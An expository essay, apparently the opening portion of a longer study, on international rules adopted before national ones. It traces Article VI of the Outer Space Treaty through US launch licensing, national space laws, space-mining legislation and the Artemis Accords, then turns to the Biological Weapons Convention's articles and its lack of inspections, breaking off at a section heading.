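# International rules written before national ones: space, biological weapons, the deep seabed, the internet, and frontier AI

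## What it means for an international rule to come first

States agreed on international rules for outer space, biological weapons, deep seabed mining and parts of the early internet before most states had the laws, agencies or experts to carry them out. Governments now face a choice about whether to do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

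On 9 September 1982 Space Services Inc., a Texas company, launched a rocket called Conestoga I from Matagorda Island. It reached a height of 195 miles, according to Hannah's *The Launch of Conestoga I* (1982). The Outer Space Treaty had obliged the United States since 1967 to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" for whatever its companies did in space, but Congress did not pass a law for licensing private launches until 1984.

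The United States was international-first in this matter because it accepted an international rule before it had a national law or agency to apply the rule. A state is national-first when it regulates at home before accepting an international rule on the same subject.

### How a treaty takes effect

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Negotiators adopt a text and their governments sign it. If the text requires ratification, as large treaties usually do, signing does not yet oblige a state to perform the treaty. The state must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification is the later act by which a state consents,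 towards other states, to be bound. A state that did not sign can often join by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

A treaty may bind nobody for years after states begin ratifying it. Its text usually sets the date or conditions for its entry into force, often a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets none, every negotiating state must consent first. A state that joins later is normally bound from the date it consents. Once bound, a state must perform the treaty in good faith and may not use its national law as an excuse for failing to. The United States could therefore hardly have answered a complaint about the 1982 launch by saying that Congress had passed no licensing law.

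The Vienna Convention, however, covers only treaties that states concluded after it came into force in 1980, and the United States has never ratified it. American courts and the executive branch still generally treat it as a record of custom on many matters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Custom here means the rules that states follow in practice out of a sense of legal obligation.

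A state that has not joined a treaty does not owe the treaty's duties, which can matter a good deal when companies choose where to register. *Legal Considerations Affecting Commercial Space Launches From International Territory* (Frankle and Steptoe, 1999) describes Sea Launch, a venture of American, Russian and Ukrainian partners that launched rockets from a platform in the Pacific. Its vessels flew the flag of Liberia, which had not joined the convention on liability for damage by space objects.

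None of these steps regulates companies. Whether a treaty binds people and firms depends on national constitutions, and Verdier and Versteeg (2015), in *International Law in National Legal Systems*, use two old labels for the main difference. In a "monist" country, a treaty takes direct effect on ratification, with no further action by the legislature. In a "dualist" country, the legislature must pass a law to bring a ratified treaty into national law. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some states pass no legislation on treaties because ratification already gives them effect in national law. The lack of a statute therefore suggests that a treaty has not become national law in Canada, but it may not suggest this in a monist country.

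Direct effect has limits, though. International law leaves states wide freedom in how they carry out their duties, but the Leiden study *The implementation of international law in the national legal order* points out that some duties require the national legislature to act. Supervising companies is a natural example, because ratification does not set up a licensing office or appoint inspectors, even where it immediately makes the treaty national law.

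The United States mixes the two types. Two thirds of the Senate must consent before the president may ratify a treaty. Once the treaty is ratified, its self-executing provisions have the force of a federal statute. Its other provisions bind the country towards other states, but courts generally cannot enforce them until Congress passes an implementing law, which makes the duty enforceable against people and companies. Courts usually decide which type a provision is from the treaty's wording. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered the clause of the UN Charter under which each member "undertakes to comply" with decisions of the International Court of Justice. It held that the clause was a commitment to future action by the political branches, not a rule that judges could apply by themselves.

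Lower courts have added that a treaty alone cannot authorize public spending or create a crime, since the Constitution leaves both to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, if a treaty needs an implementing law and Congress passes none, the United States may be in default on its international obligations even though nobody has broken domestic law.

Lawyers have argued over whether the duty to supervise private space activity, in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, takes effect in domestic law without further legislation. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, holds that Article VI is not self-executing, because its key phrase, "shall require authorization", calls for a future act of government to decide which activities need authorization and of what kind. Montgomery concludes that regulators may not keep a company out of space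 by citing the treaty alone. Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel when states negotiated the treaty, said that Article VI would prohibit strictly private, unregulated activity in space "as a matter of treaty obligation". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Dembling was describing what the United States owes other states, and Montgomery what an American company owes its government. An implementing law connects the two obligations. For launches, Congress passed one in *Public Law 98-575* (1984), which forbids anyone to launch a rocket from the United States without a licence.

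### Authority, agencies and knowledge

A state needs more than a law to apply a rule within its own jurisdiction. This ability, called domestic capacity, requires legal authority, agencies with a budget, and technical knowledge. A state may acquire these at different times, and the United States had not yet brought them together when the 1982 launch took place.

The technical knowledge was at NASA, the civilian space agency. NASA disclaimed any authority to regulate private launches, as van Fenema (1999) recounts in *The international trade in launch services*, but the agencies that did have some authority asked it to review the technical safety of the flight. The main one was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace. The only applicable rule it found dated from 1963, and officials had written it to keep the small rockets of hobbyists and scientists away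 from aircraft. The State Department treated the flight as an export because the rocket would come down in international waters. The leading space power of the day had its expertise and its regulatory authority in different agencies, so wealth and technical skill evidently do not guarantee capacity in this sense.

The gap later reappeared in a different form. By 1999 the FAA had an office of launch specialists and a statute behind it, but its authority did not extend beyond the launch. A company called Intraspace then proposed to operate a nuclear-powered tug in orbit. In a draft letter that Montgomery obtained, the FAA wrote that it could identify no government agency with continuing control over such a craft once it was in orbit, and that it would not license the launch without a favourable review.

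Money is the easiest part to overlook. A treaty can promise inspections, but in the United States it cannot fund them by itself. A federal court wrote in 1925 that a treaty is "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". Other states can have the legal authority but lack the expertise, since a government can copy a neighbour's licensing statute word for word without employing an engineer who could judge an application.

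### Three outcomes and their signs

An international rule that states accept before they can apply it may become a hollow commitment, a duty that binds a state on paper but changes neither its law nor its conduct. The signs are mostly things that are missing. The state may have no statute years after ratification, or a statute with no agency or budget, and it may never have refused a licence. These signs can mislead. A state with no rocket companies loses nothing by having no rocket law, and it seems harsh to call its promise hollow before it has had occasion to keep it. Montgomery adds that when Congress leaves an activity unregulated, it may have judged that the activity needs no regulation. The evidence is clearer when the activity begins and officials have no rules to apply to it. Verification, meaning checks by others on whether a state keeps a commitment, matters because without inspections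 or required data a hollow commitment can pass for a kept one.

Convergence is the process of national laws and conduct coming to match an international rule, and each other, after states have agreed the rule. Signs of it include statutes that repeat the treaty's terms, agencies that grant and refuse licences under them, and similar treatment of similar companies in different countries. Space law had partly converged by 2018. By Montgomery's count, Britain and France had passed laws covering all space activities, and twenty-four other countries had passed space legislation of some kind. The United States had regulated one activity at a time and left others alone.

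Counting new national laws can also make dualist countries look more faithful to treaties than they are. *Laws versus Norms*, a study of how human rights treaties affected national constitutions, found that dualist countries often wrote a treaty's rights into their constitutions after ratifying it. Monist countries were less likely to do so, probably because the treaty already served the purpose.

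The remaining possibility is that states rewrite the rule or go around it. They can rewrite it openly through a later agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when all parties to an old treaty also join a new one on the same subject, the old treaty normally applies only where it is compatible with the new one. States can also change a rule without amending it, because later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on a treaty's meaning counts in its interpretation. The duty may then shrink or grow. States bypass a rule when they decline to join, set up a parallel arrangement among a few friendly states, or license at home what the treaty was supposed to control. The same rule may have more than one of these outcomes over time. For example, American supervision of private launches was close to hollow until 1982 and became real with the 1984 licensing law.

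### Two predictions

The hopeful account of early rules is that governments can compromise more easily before an activity makes money, because few companies and ministries have a stake in it. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed to reserve space for states alone. It later accepted private operators on condition that their governments take responsibility for them, at a time when hardly any private operators existed. Once a rule is agreed, lawmakers can use the text as a template, and supporters of domestic regulation can cite it. Some evidence for this comes from Frankle and Steptoe, NASA lawyers who argued against new international rules for launches. They recalled that the State Department raised Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty as soon as a launch industry appeared, and that people used the treaties in the debate over the 1984 law to show the need for government controls.

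On the sceptical account, negotiators who write rules for an activity that hardly exists know too little about it, so they leave the terms vague and put nobody in charge of enforcement. Frankle and Steptoe also provide evidence for this. States concluded the space treaties when national activities in space meant government activities, and the treaties contain very little about the rights and duties of companies. For example, "authorization" might mean a licence, a registration or a waiver, and "continuing supervision" might mean daily oversight or a yearly visit.

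These accounts overlap. Vague wording is part of what makes early agreement easy, so the same clause can be a diplomatic success and a poor piece of regulation. The accounts differ mainly on what happens next, and on whether anyone at the national level has both the means and a reason to make the wording specific.

A third possible explanation is national interest. Frankle and Steptoe thought that governments and industry act more from national economic interest than from international legal duty. A badly run launch does most of its damage near the launch site, so a government has reason to license rockets even if it has signed no treaty. If they are right, a treaty may get credit for laws that states would have passed anyway. Studies of many treaties face a similar problem called the selection effect, where a treaty is credited with the good conduct of states that were already inclined to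 behave well when they joined.

Four dates help to tell the explanations apart:

- when states adopted the rule, when it entered into force, and when each state joined;
- when the first national laws appeared;
- when the activity became real, in the sense that someone was doing it and others could follow;
- when the rule met its first serious test, a moment at which keeping it would cost somebody something.

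National laws passed after the international rule but before the activity begins are the best evidence for the hopeful account, because little else was pressing lawmakers to act. If there is still no law by the first test, that supports the sceptics. Laws passed soon after the activity begins are ambiguous evidence. The Outer Space Treaty dates from 1967, the first private American rocket launched in 1982, and the United States passed its licensing law in 1984. Self-interest explains that sequence at least as well as the treaty does. Settling such a case also requires checking what lawmakers cited and whose wording they borrowed.

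The order can also differ between countries under the same treaty. Britain passed its space law in 1986 and France in 2008, nineteen and forty-one years after the Outer Space Treaty. Both were international-first, but a country that passes its own space law before acceding to the treaty is national-first. The order can differ even within one government. In 1962 the United States created Comsat, a private company, to develop an international satellite system. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, oversaw Comsat from the start, so the United States had a regulator for communications satellites five years before it had the treaty.

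## Outer space since 1963: a duty to supervise companies, and the laws that followed

The Outer Space Treaty mentions companies partly because of Comsat. The Soviet proposal to reserve space for states came before the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) in June 1962. A month later an American rocket launched Telstar, a communications satellite that the telephone company AT&T had built and paid for, and in August Congress created Comsat. The United States could not accept a rule that would have outlawed both the satellite and the company.

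Soviet diplomats disliked private enterprise in principle, but they also had a legal worry that other governments could share. Under international law, a state is not usually responsible for what its citizens do on their own. It is at fault only if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the harm. A company could therefore have done in orbit what its government had promised not to do, and the government could have denied breaking its promise.

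The compromise addressed this worry while still allowing companies to operate in space. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1963 as part of a declaration of legal principles. Negotiators copied it almost unchanged into Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October. Under Article VI, each state bears international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out, and must ensure that they conform to the treaty. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". On the usual reading, a state is in breach if one of its companies breaks the treaty, even if its officials were careful.

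Governments also have money at stake. Under Article VII and a 1972 liability convention, a state that launches an object, or lets someone launch it from its territory, must pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. A private satellite could expose its government to the same kind of claim, so finance ministries have a reason to want licences and insurance apart from the duty to supervise in Article VI.

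The negotiators left the meaning of "authorization" open and did not settle which state is the "appropriate" one when a company has its headquarters in one country and its launch pad in another. They also did not create an agency to check how states supervise their companies. Verification consists of little more than a UN register of launched objects and a reciprocal right to visit other states' stations on the Moon. Article VI therefore depends almost entirely on national law and officials.

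### From Norway to Matagorda Island

Norway passed the first national space law. Scientists had been firing small research rockets from the Arctic island of Andøya since 1962, and in June 1969, the year Norway ratified the treaty, the Norwegian parliament passed an act on launching objects from the country's territory. Under the act, a ministry grants permission for launches and can issue regulations to control them, according to COPUOS's *Schematic Overview of National Regulatory Frameworks for Space Activities* (2025). The act deals with launching and contains little about what a satellite does afterwards.

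The United States had far more activity in space and no such law, but for fifteen years the lack of one hardly mattered. According to the FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, American manufacturers built launch rockets only under contract to NASA or the Defense Department between 1963 and 1982. A company that wanted a satellite in orbit paid NASA, which bought the rocket and supervised the contractor who launched it. In effect, the government supervised private satellites by controlling their launches, so it was probably keeping its promise under Article VI in those years.

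That arrangement began to fail when NASA decided to retire nearly all of its disposable rockets and move every payload to the space shuttle. The shuttle could not fly often enough to meet demand, and some firms saw an opening. Among the first was Space Services, led by David Hannah, a Houston property developer. Deke Slayton, one of the original Mercury astronauts, ran its launches. The company's first rocket, the Percheron, blew up on the pad on Matagorda Island in August 1981. For its second attempt, the company built Conestoga I around a surplus Minuteman missile motor bought from NASA. The rocket carried a dummy payload and flew for about ten minutes before it fell into the Gulf of Mexico.

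According to the FAA, Space Services had to deal with 18 federal agencies and 22 statutes to make that flight. None of the statutes was written for private space launches. The oddest improvisation was the use of arms-export law. The State Department classed the test flight as an export, although there was no buyer, and the flight needed a licence because rockets are on the department's list of munitions.

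An export licence gave the government a way to refuse a launch, but it was a poor fit for Article VI. Officials who license arms exports mainly ask whether a sale would harm American security or foreign policy. They are not suited to judge whether a rocket might hit a boat, and they have no reason to follow the object after launch. The US government could not have told another government which agency was supervising Space Services, because several agencies were each reviewing one aspect of the flight.

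The experience led to bills in Congress and disagreement over which agency should take charge. According to the FAA, a House bill would have given the lead to the Commerce Department and a Senate bill would have given it to the FAA, while others proposed the State Department or NASA. President Reagan had already made private activity in space a national goal in July 1982, two months before the flight. In May 1983 he directed that the government would license and supervise commercial launches "only to the extent required to meet its national and international obligations" and to keep the public safe. An interagency group then studied the question for four months but did not recommend a lead agency. In November Reagan chose the Department of Transportation, citing its experience deregulating airlines and railways. Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, promised companies a single office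 in place of up to 17 agencies, by her count. An executive order formalized the choice in February 1984.

Congress followed in October with the *Commercial Space Launch Act* (1984), which turned the duty of authorization into a law that officials could enforce. The Act requires a licence from the secretary of transportation to launch a rocket or run a launch site, and American citizens and companies also need one to launch abroad. The secretary must decide on an application within 180 days. Licensees must admit federal observers to launch sites and factories, and officials may inspect and seize equipment. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $100,000, and every further day counts as a new violation. Under the Act, a launch no longer counts as an export merely because the rocket leaves the country.

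The treaty had some influence on this text. Congress listed compliance with international obligations among its reasons for regulating, and it told the secretary to take those obligations into account when setting the amount of liability insurance. But the test for granting a licence is based on public safety, national security and foreign policy. Reagan's choice of department and Dole's speeches suggest a simpler motive, to make launches easier. Space Services had faced too many regulators, and putting one department in charge solved that problem while also giving the United States the single responsible authority that Article VI seems to call for. The outcome was not entirely a coincidence, since the State Department did use the treaty to argue for controls.

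At first the new office had little to do, because the shuttle was still carrying commercial satellites at subsidized prices and few American firms tried to compete. After the Challenger accident in January 1986, Reagan restricted the shuttle to payloads that needed it, and a private launch industry emerged. Space Services made the first licensed launch in March 1989, sending a scientific payload on a suborbital flight. By June 2026 the office, which the FAA took over in 1995, had licensed or permitted more than 1,170 launches and re-entries by companies, without a death or injury among the public. At least for launches, the United States is carrying out the duty to supervise companies that it accepted in 1967.

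### Counting the laws

COPUOS keeps the fullest comparison of national space laws. Its 2025 overview has entries for 51 states, though the introduction names only 49, omitting Kenya and Slovenia. Not all of these entries describe laws that carry out Article VI, and COPUOS leaves 13 of the states out of its comparative table. Four of the 13 (Ghana, Kenya, Namibia and Pakistan) submitted only policy papers. The other nine submitted mainly decrees or laws that set up an agency, a commission or an advisory committee. For example, Poland's 2014 act created an agency to support the Polish space industry, and Colombia's 2006 decree created a body to coordinate policy. Costa Rica is a borderline case, since its agency can also authorize and supervise private activities.

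Eleven of the 38 states in the table have something short of a general licensing rule. Argentina, Italy, Peru and Spain mainly had rules on registration or liability, and the Philippines had an act creating an agency. Germany and Canada had detailed licensing for satellites that photograph the Earth, and Canada approves launches under its aviation regulations. Algeria, Azerbaijan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan have general space laws, but the overview's summaries do not describe a clear permit that a private operator must obtain before launching or operating a satellite. The other 27 states require such permission, and the table gives the year of the first rule in each.

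| Decade | States and year of first licensing rule | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Norway (1969) | 1 |
| 1970s | none | 0 |
| 1980s | Sweden (1982), United States (1984), United Kingdom (1986) | 3 |
| 1990s | Russia (1993), South Africa (1993), Ukraine (1996), Australia (1998) | 4 |
| 2000s | Brazil (2001), China (2002), Belgium (2005), South Korea (2005), Netherlands (2007), France (2008) | 6 |
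| 2010s | Nigeria (2010), Austria (2011), Denmark (2016), Japan (2016), New Zealand (2017), Finland (2018), Portugal (2019) | 7 |
| 2020s | Armenia (2020), Luxembourg (2020), Malaysia (2022), Slovenia (2022), Liechtenstein (2023), Slovakia (2024) | 6 |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Brazil and China license launches through agency rules rather than a full statute. Australia's act is dated 2018 in the overview because parliament renamed and revised a 1998 law. Counting the four doubtful general laws would raise the total to 31, adding three to the 2010s and one to the 2020s, and would make the acceleration steeper.

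The count is also too low, because COPUOS relies on what governments send in. The overview omits a law from Uzbekistan and a 2023 decree from Djibouti on authorizing launches, both of which are in *National Space Law*, a collection kept by the UN's space office, UNOOSA. It also omits the United Arab Emirates' 2019 space law. Italy enacted a general space law in June 2025, a month after the overview appeared.

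More than 110 states have joined the Outer Space Treaty, and after nearly sixty years roughly a quarter of them had a licensing rule. Most of the others have no company with anything to launch, so that figure makes the record look worse than it is. India is a more significant gap, because its first private rocket flew in November 2022, yet it was still authorizing companies through an executive body, without a space act, when COPUOS published its overview.

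Licensing statutes, unlike decrees that only create an agency, turn "continuing supervision" into rules that officials can apply. Austria's act of 2011 requires an operator to show that it is competent and reliable, will limit space debris, and has at least €60 million of insurance, although the minister can lower this sum for scientific missions. Officials may enter the operator's premises and inspect its papers. If the minister withdraws an authorization and the operator ignores instructions, the minister can hand control of the satellite to someone else. Anyone who operates without authorization faces a fine of at least €20,000. In Belgium the same offence can bring up to a year in prison.

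In December 2013 the General Assembly gathered such provisions into a set of recommendations on national space legislation. It advised states to define which activities their law covers, and to apply that law both on their territory and to their citizens and companies abroad. A competent authority should grant, modify and withdraw authorizations under published conditions that reflect the state's treaty duties. States could supervise operators through means such as inspections and regular reports, and sanction those who break the conditions. The recommendations also cover national registers, insurance, and the sale of a satellite in orbit to a foreign owner, a case the 1967 treaty had not provided for.

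The non-binding recommendations were based on a COPUOS working group's study, over several years, of existing national laws. Austria's act contained most of the items two years before the General Assembly listed them. A vague international rule had led to a few national laws. Those laws shaped an international model, which perhaps influenced later ones. Of the 27 states in the table, sixteen legislated in the 44 years up to 2013 and eleven in the eleven years after it. Cheaper small satellites may also explain the faster pace, because they gave many countries their first space companies just as the model became available.

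The timing of individual laws favours the second explanation, since governments mostly legislated when a satellite or rocket from their country was about to launch or had just launched. Austria's act came into force fourteen months before its first two satellites launched in February 2013. Finland legislated in January 2018, after its first satellites had launched in 2017. New Zealand passed its act in July 2017, some weeks after Rocket Lab's first launch from the Māhia Peninsula. The treaty had more influence on the content of the laws than on their timing. New Zealand's act lists carrying out the treaty's duties among its purposes, and Brazil requires a company that wants to launch from its territory to prove that its home country has licensed it in accordance with Article VI.

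Countries also differed in whether they joined the treaty or passed a space law first. Azerbaijan joined in 2013 and passed its law ten years later. Malaysia signed in 1967 but had not ratified the treaty when its parliament passed a licensing law in 2022, after what COPUOS calls a lengthy drafting process. Its national law came first, though its drafters had half a century of treaty law to work from.

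### What American law still leaves out

The gap that troubled the FAA when Intraspace proposed its orbital tug comes from the 1984 Act. Congress told the secretary to check that a payload has any licence that other federal laws require. If no other law requires one, the secretary may stop the launch on grounds of safety, national security or foreign policy. This review happens only once, before launch. After launch, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controls the satellite's use of radio, and the Commerce Department licenses it if it photographs the Earth. No agency has general authority over anything else a company does in orbit or on the Moon.

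Officials have stretched these powers a long way. In 2016 Moon Express obtained the first American approval for a private Moon landing by volunteering information about its plans so that the FAA could complete a payload review. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, even though the FCC had refused permission because it doubted that other operators could track them. The FAA's review did not apply to a foreign launch. The FCC had authority over Swarm only because satellites need radio frequencies, and it obtained a $900,000 settlement.

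In March 2026 the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce acknowledged in its *Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* that in-space manufacturing, orbital computing, satellite servicing, lunar operations and private stations "all fall outside of the existing legislative authorities". It also listed mining the Moon for helium and rare earths among the activities that may need specific commitments. Companies have already flown satellite servicing missions under the existing licences.

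If Montgomery is right that Article VI does not take effect without a statute, a company could operate a space station that no agency has authorized without breaking American law. Even if the treaty does not bind companies, the 1984 Act lets the secretary block a payload that would jeopardize foreign policy, and putting the country in breach of a treaty could plausibly do that. But this reading would let the FAA refuse every new kind of mission because Congress had failed to assign a supervisor, which punishes the company for the government's omission.

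In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill telling officials not to presume that the treaty's obligations fall on private companies, but the Senate never passed it. In 2023 a House committee and the Biden White House proposed competing plans for authorizing new kinds of space mission, and neither became law.

President Trump then tried to close the gap without Congress. Executive Order 14335, signed on 13 August 2025, told the Commerce Department to propose a process for activities that Article VI covers but are "not clearly or straightforwardly governed by existing regulatory frameworks". The Office of Space Commerce responded with a Space Commerce Certification. A company describes its mission and commits to a short set of requirements. The office circulates the application to other agencies, which can raise concerns about security, safety or international obligations. If they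 raise none, the office issues the certificate within 120 days, free of charge. The FAA and the FCC may then accept the certificate in place of parts of their own reviews.

The certificate is voluntary. The office argues that its statutory mission to foster the growth of the space industry is enough authority for a scheme that companies choose to join, which implies that it could not require them to join. Companies may still use the older licences alone, in which case the department "may work with the interagency to maintain insight" into what they do. A voluntary certificate is an odd fit with a treaty under which private activity "shall require" authorization. The FAA and the FCC could make a certificate binding by writing it into their own licences, and the proposal suggests that they do so. Supervision would then cover any company that needs one of those licences and chooses the certificate,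 which may be most companies.

*Cleared for Launch*, a commentary by the law firm Adams and Reese, observes that the department appears to be bypassing the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to give notice and take comments before issuing rules. The firm doubts that those who benefit will complain. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that a scheme meant to reduce uncertainty could add to it.

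By December 2026 the executive order had produced a pilot and several draft rules. The Office of Space Commerce had picked four companies in November, was evaluating their mission concepts, and had published a first version of the application form for comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. The FAA had proposed three changes to its launch safety rules, covering, among other things, how operators show that they protect the public against accidents with many casualties. Comments were open until 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). A wider overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027, according to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026). Fifty-nine years after the treaty, the United States still has no statute that assigns anyone to supervise a private space station.

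### Europe's attempt at a single law

Eleven of the European Union's 27 members appear in the licensing table above. Their laws all start from Article VI but differ on insurance, fees, debris and the treatment of foreign operators, so a company can choose among them. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act to replace some of these national rules with common ones on safety and on the resilience and environmental effects of space systems. The EU's founding treaties do not let it harmonize national laws under its space policy, so the Commission based the proposal on its powers over the single market.

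On 19 November 2026 the European Parliament's industry committee backed the proposed EU Space Act, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). Its members want a network for sharing information on threats and a common method for calculating a mission's environmental footprint. They would also fit the security rules into the EU's existing cybersecurity directive. The Act also needs the agreement of the EU's governments, which rejected a third rewrite of the text in December, according to SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026). Europe's separate national laws seem to be roughly in line with the treaty, but considerably less in line with each other.

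### Who owns what a company mines

National licensing laws added detail to a duty that the treaty already contained, while national mining laws addressed whether extracted resources can be owned, which the treaty's negotiators had left unsettled. Article II provides that space, including the Moon, "is not subject to national appropriation", whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. No state can own a piece of the Moon, but the article does not mention ore that somebody has dug out of it.

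Negotiators in COPUOS tried to settle this with a further treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979. It declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, a principle also found in the law of the deep seabed. Under Article 11 nobody can own natural resources "in place", and the parties agree to set up an international regime for exploiting them once exploitation is about to become feasible. The agreement entered into force in 1984 after five ratifications, but fewer than twenty states ever joined, and neither the Soviet Union nor China was among them. In the United States the L5 Society, which wanted people to settle in space, lobbied against it, and the Senate never took it up. Saudi Arabia withdrew with effect from January 2024, after signing the rival Artemis Accords.

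Congress gave a different answer in November 2015 with the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act. The Act lets American citizens possess, own, transport, use and sell resources they recover from an asteroid or the Moon, in accordance with the country's international obligations. It states that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. It also makes the right "subject to authorization and continuing supervision by the Federal Government", repeating the wording of Article VI. But Congress did not assign any agency to authorize or supervise mining. Eleven years later, mining is on the Commerce Department's list of activities without a clear regulator, and American miners have no settled procedure for getting permission.

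Luxembourg's law of July 2017 was more thorough. It declares that space resources can be appropriated, and it requires a company to obtain a minister's authorization for each mission. Luxembourg had no general space law until December 2020, when it passed one on the same day as the law approving the 1974 convention on registering space objects. So it legislated on space mining three years before satellites, even though it already had many satellites and no one was yet mining in space. It probably hoped to attract mining companies. Japan followed with an act on space resources in 2021.

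Here, governments that passed laws before the activity began seem to have been competing for an industry and using the freedom that an unclear article left them, although laws that come before the activity usually support the hopeful account of early rules.

These states then promoted their interpretation internationally. In October 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for exploring the Moon, and more than fifty states had signed by 2025. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II, and they accept temporary "safety zones" around each other's operations. Some parties to the Moon Agreement, including Australia and the Netherlands, have also signed the Accords. The two texts are compatible if the Agreement's ban on owning resources "in place" allows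 ownership after extraction. Earlier in 2020, President Trump had ordered the State Department to oppose any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary international law.

Supporters of this reading compare mining to fishing. Nobody owns the high seas, but whoever catches a fish there owns the fish. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept the Moon rocks they brought home and that no government seriously objected. They can also argue that the Moon Agreement would not have needed to mention resources if Article II already covered them. Critics rely on the words "by means of use" in Article II. A mine needs exclusive control of its site for years, so in their view it is hard to separate owning the ore from controlling the land, and a safety zone makes the mine look even more like a territorial claim.

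Another argument for mining is that Article II forbids only "national" appropriation, so companies may do what states cannot. This is the weakest of the arguments, because under the 1963 bargain a company's activities count as national activities. If a company could appropriate what its state cannot, Article VI would not do what the Soviet negotiators wanted it to do. The American and Luxembourg laws are easier to defend on the ground that extracted material is not territory, which applies to both states and companies.

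The Artemis Accords look designed to serve as later practice showing that the parties to the Outer Space Treaty agree on Article II, since the signatories state what the article means and do not propose to amend it. But the signatories make up about half of the treaty's parties, and neither Russia nor China is among them. Russian officials have called the arrangement too centred on the United States, and a COPUOS working group has been trying since 2021 to draft principles that everyone could accept. National laws have therefore settled the matter in a few countries and strengthened one side of the argument elsewhere. They seem to have bypassed the Moon Agreement, which most space powers never joined, and narrowed Article II for the states that agree with them.

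Meanwhile, practice is building up slowly. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, including one that charged one dollar, mainly to establish that such sales were possible. In November 2022 Japan issued the first licence under its resources act to ispace, a Tokyo company that planned to collect lunar soil and transfer ownership of it to NASA. The company's lander crashed on the Moon the following April before collecting any.

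## Biological weapons since 1969: a ban without inspectors

Unlike private spaceflight, which hardly existed when states agreed to supervise it, biological weapons were already in several countries' arsenals when states agreed to ban them. The United States gave up its own before any treaty required it to.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He told the military to dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The army had destroyed the stockpile by 1973. A review for Nixon had found little military use for these weapons. Diseases take days to disable an enemy and can spread back to the side that released them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for much poorer countries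 to build, so a nuclear power stood to gain if nobody had them.

The United States therefore had a national rule for its own armed forces before there was an international one. But Nixon's order applied only to officials. Congress did not make it a federal crime for private citizens to produce biological weapons until twenty years later.

Britain had proposed in 1968 to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union held out for a single treaty on both until March 1971. That August, it and the United States submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling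 of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the treaty's small secretariat.

The selection effect is clear in the early membership. The United States had destroyed its stockpile before the convention took effect, and Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, so neither decision can be credited to the convention. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were its three depositaries, the governments that look after a treaty's official texts.

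### Four articles

The convention defines banned biological agents by their purpose. Under Article I, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful uses. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. This wording allows vaccine makers to keep the live pathogens they need, and a list of forbidden organisms would soon have gone out of date. But it makes a breach hard to recognize, because an inspector who found a tank of anthrax bacteria would still have to work out what the owner wanted it for.

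Article IV requires each party, in accordance with its constitution, to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control, according to *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The article sets no deadline and does not say whether a criminal law is among the necessary measures. The European Union has argued that it creates an "obligation of result", according to a University of Bradford briefing. On that reading, a government that passes a law but fails to stop a weapons-maker has not met its obligation.

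The other two articles deal with suspected breaches. Article V requires parties to consult each other about any problem. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate if the Council investigates. The Council's five permanent members, all of which are now parties, can each veto an investigation, so the procedure is of little use against any of them.

The convention provided for no inspections, no compulsory declarations and no staff. Britain's 1969 draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but the superpowers left this out. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors into its military sites. Western officials also doubted that inspections would work, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory and a country can regrow a destroyed stock from a small sample. The United States had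 already given up its own weapons and thought they had little military value, so it may have seen little risk in trusting the others.

### The Soviet Union after 1972

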